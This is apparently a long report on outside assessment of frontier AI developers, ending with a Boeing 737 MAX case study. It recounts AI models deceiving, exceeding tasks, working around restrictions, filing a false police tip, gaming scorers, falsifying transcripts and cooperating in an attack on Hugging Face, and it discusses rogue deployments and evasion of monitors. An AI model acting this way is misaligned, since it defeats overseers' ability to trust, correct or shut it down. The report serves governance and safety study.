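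To spot the shared record, a reviewer needs to know where the filter gets its information. An engineer on the product team might know this but not see it as a weakness, while an independent reviewer might be looking for such weaknesses but can't find this one unless the vendor provides the design documents. A safety case is most useful when the vendor gives it to somebody who has both this knowledge and a reason to look for faults.

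*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies set up processes for producing and reviewing safety cases, and that governments support research on them and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. OpenAI now wants frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to continue only once structured safety documents exist for them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This is a fair excuse for an incomplete case, but a vendor with an incomplete case also has less justification for releasing the system.

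### Models at work before release

A company's own staff often use a model before customers do. They may give it access to code, internal messages and the systems that train its successors, so a release review can come too late. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers about this in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One company replied that outside evaluators had finished their tests only after broad internal deployment had begun. Another said that only the outside tests on situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks had come before broad internal deployment.

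Internal use can reveal faults that testing misses. In July 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model it had trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Staff found these failures because they could watch the model work. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company takes this as support for releasing models gradually.

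The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework applies before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a response that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment and a longer delay to the largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development because of safety concerns.

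Both the pause and the new monitoring burdened the company. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. But OpenAI did not stop everything. Some Astra training and evaluation met the new security requirements while many other jobs stayed paused. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to revise the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after the finding about Astra, the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. It launched GPT-6 Astra that month. OpenAI may well have followed its rule, if it settled on suitable safeguards before the affected work resumed. Checking this would require dated internal records.

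By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Companies now recognise that internal use has its own dangers, which makes it a natural stage for independent assessors to start work. They can watch the model do real tasks and report before customers depend on it.

### Looking for internal audit

None of these documents describes an internal audit function that reports to the board, as in the Three Lines Model.

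OpenAI comes closest with the "legal and compliance reviews" in its governance framework, which check whether the people managing risk follow the rules. The company also assesses the framework at least once a year, and its legal department oversees any updates. These checks are worthwhile, but OpenAI doesn't say that the people who do them answer to the board. Outside firms examine its information security against recognised standards. They could find, for example, that too many people have access to the model's weights, but it isn't their job to judge whether the model is safe to release.

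Anthropic's external reviewers may be more independent than internal auditors, since the trust approves them. But they are not employees, and they review one report rather than having a permanent right to look into anything. Google's Launch Review forum makes decisions, so it can't be the independent check on them.

The word "audit" in a company document does not always refer to a review of its releases. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's answers to detailed questions about disclosure, quotes a passage from a section that OpenAI titled "Data Input Controls and Audit". The passage explains how website owners can stop OpenAI's crawler from collecting their pages. A developer can score well on openness about its crawler even if nobody checks its release decisions for the board.

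A company may have internal auditors that its safety framework doesn't mention. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are listed, and listed companies usually have internal auditors for their accounts and other controls. The companies could easily disclose whether any of those auditors has ever examined a decision to release a model.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working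 without human help. People would then have watched it less, which would have made these faults more dangerous.

This is good evidence that in-house testing can find a serious fault and that managers will sometimes act on it. It is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the company's resignations and dismissals. But the decision may have been easier than it looks, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before. Cancelling its only new model while a competitor was ahead would have been harder.

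The public also knows little about how OpenAI reached the decision. Under the framework, deception matters mainly as evidence against a claim that the safeguards are good enough, and is not itself a tracked ability. "The bar" may therefore have been a number, a judgment by the Safety Advisory Group, or the chief executive's own view. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but a model it never deploys can fall outside that promise. As a result, outsiders may learn the most about models that passed, although they would learn more about how strict the review is from those that failed.

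A failed test also does not explain the deception. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). If it scored better, someone with checkpoints and training records from both models would have the best chance of telling whether it was more honest or better at hiding deception.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's problem arose earlier, during internal testing and use of its models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

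In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A release review could not have prevented this incident, because the danger arose during a test rather than a release. Haiku 4.5 was also small and less capable than Anthropic's best model, and a framework that concentrates on dangerous abilities gives reviewers little reason to worry about such a model filling in a web form. Someone who understood how the model was set up might have worried, since the incident required only live internet access and a task that led to a police website.

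Faster monitoring would help, but OpenAI's target of raising an alert within 30 minutes applies only after its monitoring system has surfaced concerning activity. If the system classifies a submitted form as ordinary browsing, the 30 minutes never start. An independent engineer could test for such misses by planting harmless "false tips" in a closed copy of the web and counting how many the monitors catch.

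Anthropic deserves credit for investigating and for publishing the results, including embarrassing ones. A company that investigated less would have had a cleaner public record, which makes it hard to compare vendors by their reported incidents. This is a reason to give outsiders the underlying logs.

### Under pressure of a launch

Companies are most tempted to depart from their frameworks at launch, and the documents leave them a lot of room to do so. OpenAI "may" seek independent opinions and will arrange outside tests "when available and feasible". It may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are serious, but in a race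 the same executives who want to launch would decide whether the company had met them.

The emails before the Hugging Face attack show that executives had put the schedule first, which a reader of the Preparedness Framework would have had no way to know. A company that follows its procedure well can look the same from outside as one that follows it badly, until a journalist or a former employee describes what happened.

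The difference should be easy to see inside the company. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasons. An auditor with access to those files could check whether each recommendation came before the launch date was fixed, how many days the group had to read the evidence, and how often leadership overruled it. If the group had recommended against 5 of the last 20 launches and leadership had gone ahead with all 5, the board would need to know. If it had never recommended against a launch, the auditor should find out whether all the models were safe or whether staff had learned not to send it bad news. Answering these questions doesn't require access to a model's weights, and even a vendor as small as the hospital's could let somebody do it in a few days.

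## Outside assessors working within AI companies

In 2026, several frontier developers let outsiders read internal records, question staff and study models that no customer had used. Until then, an outside assessment was usually a short test of a model nearly ready for release.

### A week with a nearly finished model

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside evaluators tested how well GPT-5, launched in 2025, could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms. Evaluators got early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own results. Some also got versions with fewer safeguards, or could read the model's chain of thought. In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they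 published. OpenAI's contracts treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential.

Outside assessors often had little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time than it wanted with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. METR thought more work would have produced higher scores, and noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. It added that testing abilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch.

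Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to run tests they have already built. If the hospital assistant gave one toddler an adult dose on the Thursday of such a week, they could report the error but would probably have to leave the explanation to the vendor.

More days of testing would not solve the whole problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers from the company's internal use of it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to a warning, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research reported that a training method it had studied with OpenAI greatly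 reduced covert misbehavior, but the models' growing evaluation awareness made this result hard to interpret.

Some outsiders reviewed a company's reasoning instead of testing its model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, for example, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its method. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

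METR did similar reviews for Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the redactions would hide from the public. Anthropic revised its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. In March, METR (2026) published its comments on the first version and prepared a second review, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both reviews is good practice because a reader who saw only the final report would not know what the reviewers had changed.

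### Four companies in one month

METR then tried assessing whole companies. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as one METR could repeat at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

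METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that within months agents would be able to make them considerably harder to shut down.

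Each company received a private report and decided which of its secrets METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report, though companies had often had that right in the past. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

Any of the companies could also have withdrawn before approving its information for publication, without METR telling the public. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, the assessors find a serious problem at four, and two of those four withdraw. The public report would cover eight companies and describe problems at two, a rate of 25% instead of 40%. METR names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

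Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

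METR does not take payment for such assessments, but it relies on companies for access to their models and for free computing credits. Refusing fees therefore removes only part of the pressure to be lenient.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how they worked.

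They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI beforehand, including which models took part, what instructions the models had received, how they reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behavior.

OpenAI had planned a visit of only two days. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of a break-in. The investigators told OpenAI that this set was too limited, and it invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board where the attack took shape. (Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300.)

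The extra records changed the investigators' understanding. Until their last visit, they thought a term the agents kept using meant a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

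They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. A flaw in the benchmark had given many agents impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack. Their actions seemed aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing the answers. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. An evaluator testing one agent at a time could not have observed this cooperation.

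The three investigators could not read all the evidence themselves, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each had been only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for the whole set. So the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits. The agents made some errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and probably others that they never found. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models whose agents had used the message board, so the investigators relied partly on a model they were investigating to sort the evidence.

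They could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could put the model in a similar situation again to see what it would do.

The private version of the investigators' report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some others. They said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they described. They also worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident, and said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

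OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report covered events before and after the attack, while the 91-page outside report dealt mostly with how the agents collaborated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and did little to examine the company's decisions or safety culture. He thought the outside report was far more revealing about the agents. The outside assessors could not examine the company's conduct themselves, because their agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

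### Pledges of access

The attack increased pressure on the companies to let outsiders see more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this step as a commitment by frontier companies to give outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Sam Altman made the promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to Korbak and colleagues.

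Unlike a visiting tester, an employee can usually ask a colleague why a launch date moved, or follow a link in an old document to another that nobody would have thought to hand over. In their open letter later that month, the experts therefore asked for the same access as a highly privileged employee.

Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the results. It proposed that companies make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. This gives a short visit a clear aim, but a company may never make a claim about its weakest point. The hospital vendor, for example, might claim that the assistant calculates doses correctly and not mention who can switch off the dose ceiling.

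### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already begun a longer visit to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

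METR had to study how the company worked, more than the model itself, to learn whether the model was speeding up research. A model can be good at writing code without speeding up research much, for instance if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the company's models had improved on this index since October 2025 with how fast they had improved before:

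| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but considered this very uncertain.

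Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

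Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason because a guide to faster AI research would help every competitor and could make the race more dangerous. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list in general terms the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

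The finding spread much more easily than its qualifications. In AP's (2026) summary, Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, although METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. An outside assessment can start a public debate even when most of the evidence stays private, but participants have to take the assessor's word for the important parts.

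### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said that the assessors would receive some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on the evaluation, including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with engineers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

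| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | The public, through two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | OpenAI's announcement does not name one |
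| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | The public and a board committee |
| Goodfire | How the model's internals change during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own tools | OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI chose the training run, but METR may set its own priorities within it. This kind of independence is valuable because METR can follow up on something odd in the records without first persuading OpenAI that it matters.

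Goodfire's work comes closest to understanding a network in the sense of explaining it from its internals. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it resembles contract work. A vendor could reasonably hire engineers on these terms to make a model safer, but their findings would give outsiders less assurance than a report written for the public.

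Apollo Research has the largest announced team. If its six people work full time for the four months, that is about 500 days of work, compared with about 140 for METR's stay at Anthropic and 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
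- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because clean records are reassuring only to someone who knows how well the monitors work. As an invented example, suppose Apollo initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has attempted subversion, then finds no attempt in the records. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 2% if the monitors would catch 90% of models that tried, but only to about 18% if they would catch 10%.

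The first claim is about causes, so to judge it Apollo has to study what training rewarded, much as an engineer might study the drafts used to train the hospital assistant. If Apollo found that training had rewarded deception, it would have reason to expect deception in untested situations.

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December, is the shortest announced. Transluce will check OpenAI's tests as well as its models, which could reveal why a model that passed the tests still caused trouble. It has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or directly to the board committee that oversees safety. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

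### Talking to staff

An assessor who wants to know why a company made a decision usually has to ask the people who made it. During the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the records had been compiled and what they thought had happened.

The November rules are more formal. Apollo's team can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to additional people. But an employee who wants to report a manager may be unwilling to once the company knows about the conversation.

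Apollo also cannot publish information based only on an employee's word. OpenAI must formally confirm the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo must establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A good argument for this rule is that employees can be mistaken, and a rumour gains authority when a respected assessor prints it. At the hospital vendor, an engineer might tell an assessor that the dose ceiling has been off since March. If the assessor can find the change in a log, the rule does no harm, because the log is better evidence than the engineer's memory. If nobody kept a log, the vendor could block the finding by declining to confirm it. The report would then contain a vague note about a refused attestation, and hospitals would not know that it concerned the dose ceiling.

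### Redactions and conflicts of interest

The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their wording, though each company controls its own secrets:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact, or ask to | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
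| What the assessor may disclose about redactions | That they occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | None described in METR's opening statement | Employees' information needs attestation or independent proof | No results about models that exist only inside OpenAI |

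Apollo's terms rule out redactions that protect the company's image, which makes them seem better in principle, but these would often be hard to distinguish from redactions that keep information from competitors. A description of how a training run went wrong, for example, is embarrassing and may also be useful to a competitor. The terms also don't fully determine what gets published. METR's agreement let Anthropic remove anything private, yet METR published a conclusion that many readers found alarming.

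The comparison does not show whether Anthropic has kept its September pledge better than OpenAI has. METR's visit began a month before the pledge and covered one subject. Anthropic also redacted evidence about how to do research faster, which is probably more valuable to competitors than most evidence about a model's misbehavior.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules are needed because the field is small. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, helped found Apollo Research in 2023. Apollo has also helped OpenAI test training methods designed to prevent scheming, so it could end up assessing models trained with methods it had worked on. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

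None of this shows that the assessors are biased. Familiarity also makes them faster, since someone who has worked on OpenAI's training methods needs less time to understand the records. But a company that may become an assessor's employer or owner has influence even when it pays nothing for the assessment. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before the pilot. That screening protects OpenAI's secrets, but an outside body would be better placed to judge whether an assessor was too friendly to the company.

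### The argument over OpenAI's terms

Critics quickly compared the pilots with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said employees are valuable because they help outsiders find their own blind spots.

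The Slack restriction matters because people write differently in messages and in formal documents. The hospital vendor might write in its manual that the dose ceiling is always on, while someone posts "filter off until Monday" in the product team's channel. An assessor who saw only documents the vendor selected would probably see the manual but not the message. Messages also contain personal matters and commercial secrets, so a company has reasons not to hand over all of them. It could let assessors search them on its premises, under supervision, and remove private details before anything left the building.

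OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims being examined.

The assessors agree with the critics that their access was not comparable to an employee's, and Transluce wrote this before the pilot began. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, though OpenAI may well have met its separate commitment to the White House. He also credits OpenAI for choosing credible groups and useful subjects when nobody was forcing it to act.

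The argument continued after work had started. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain its working conditions. OpenAI's older contracts made even their own terms confidential, so an assessor bound by one might have had to publish a weak result without saying why it was weak. The right to explain does not give assessors the access they lack, but it makes it harder for a company to present an incomplete assessment as a clean one.

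### What inside access revealed

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. During its visit to the company, METR read the private version of Anthropic's safety report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under twice the earlier pace. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be more than double.

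METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was not false. But METR's own main estimate had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not show whether the company was above or below two, and readers of the public version could not tell how close it was.

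In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. More thorough testing would not have resolved this disagreement, because it was partly about how fast people at Anthropic were working.

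Outside assessors have also used their access inside companies to examine the safeguards around a model. METR, for example, has stress-tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

### What assessors could not judge

The Hugging Face investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced agents that would behave this way. The agreed scope did not cover that question, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

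The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation would require. The inquiry had only some of it:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behavior | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
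| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of them while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found no sign of larger changes but could not rule them out, since a skilful enough falsification would leave no trace in a transcript.

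At Anthropic, METR could not be sure how much of the acceleration came from AI. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. More access might not have helped, because the company's own researchers were also uncertain about that evidence.

More access could have helped with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has the training data, and it could restore the deactivated model in a secure setting if it judged the risk acceptable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning and might be the last one. OpenAI can close the message board the agents used, but until somebody works out which parts of training made hundreds of them willing to join the attack, outsiders will have little basis for predicting what the next generation of agents will do when given an impossible task.

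## Case reports from aircraft, cars, spaceflight, banking and accounting

Outside assessors have worked inside frontier AI companies for less than a year, so nobody yet knows whether their reports will prevent accidents. Other industries have checked complicated systems for decades, and when those checks failed, official inquiries often recorded who had understood the system, how free they were to object, and what happened afterwards.

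### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed. On the Indonesian flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it.

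Boeing's engineers understood the system best. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had to approve the aircraft, but American law lets it delegate much of this work to a manufacturer's employees. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that the Boeing organisation doing the delegated work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including only 24 engineers, who covered every Boeing airliner.

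The FAA at first let Boeing's delegated staff accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents about MCAS, then delegated those too. JATR concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not independently judge whether Boeing was checking it properly. Some FAA staff had heard of the system, but Boeing's descriptions of it were scattered across many documents. Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds without updating the certification plans. The FAA received the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that left out important assumptions.

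Boeing assumed, for example, that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome this. But the four seconds came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and JATR could find no study that supported the figure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, says that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Four of Boeing's delegated employees knew about this. Boeing was not required to disclose it, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

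In the safety assessment, Boeing also had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, a figure for how often the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so MCAS itself had to meet a target of only 1 in 10,000. JATR thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help engineers choose test flights and did not belong in this calculation. Someone who knew where the figure came from could have objected to it without testing anything.

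In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing's procedures also required them to try to settle questions internally before going to the FAA's experts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes one delegated employee who agreed in 2013 not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because emphasising it could bring more scrutiny and more pilot training. In 2016, more than two years before the first crash, another raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not pass them to the FAA.

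JATR believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been involved in certifying MCAS. JATR made this judgment in hindsight, after spending two weeks on Boeing's documents. The FAA's independence was also limited, since its managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts in several cases, including over lightning protection on the 787. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

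Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. Before it flew again, the FAA (2021) reviewed both its dependence on a single sensor and the repeated commands. The agency was also far more involved in approving a later version, the MAX-7. It performed or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work and required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system, according to the FAA (2026), but the review took almost a decade.

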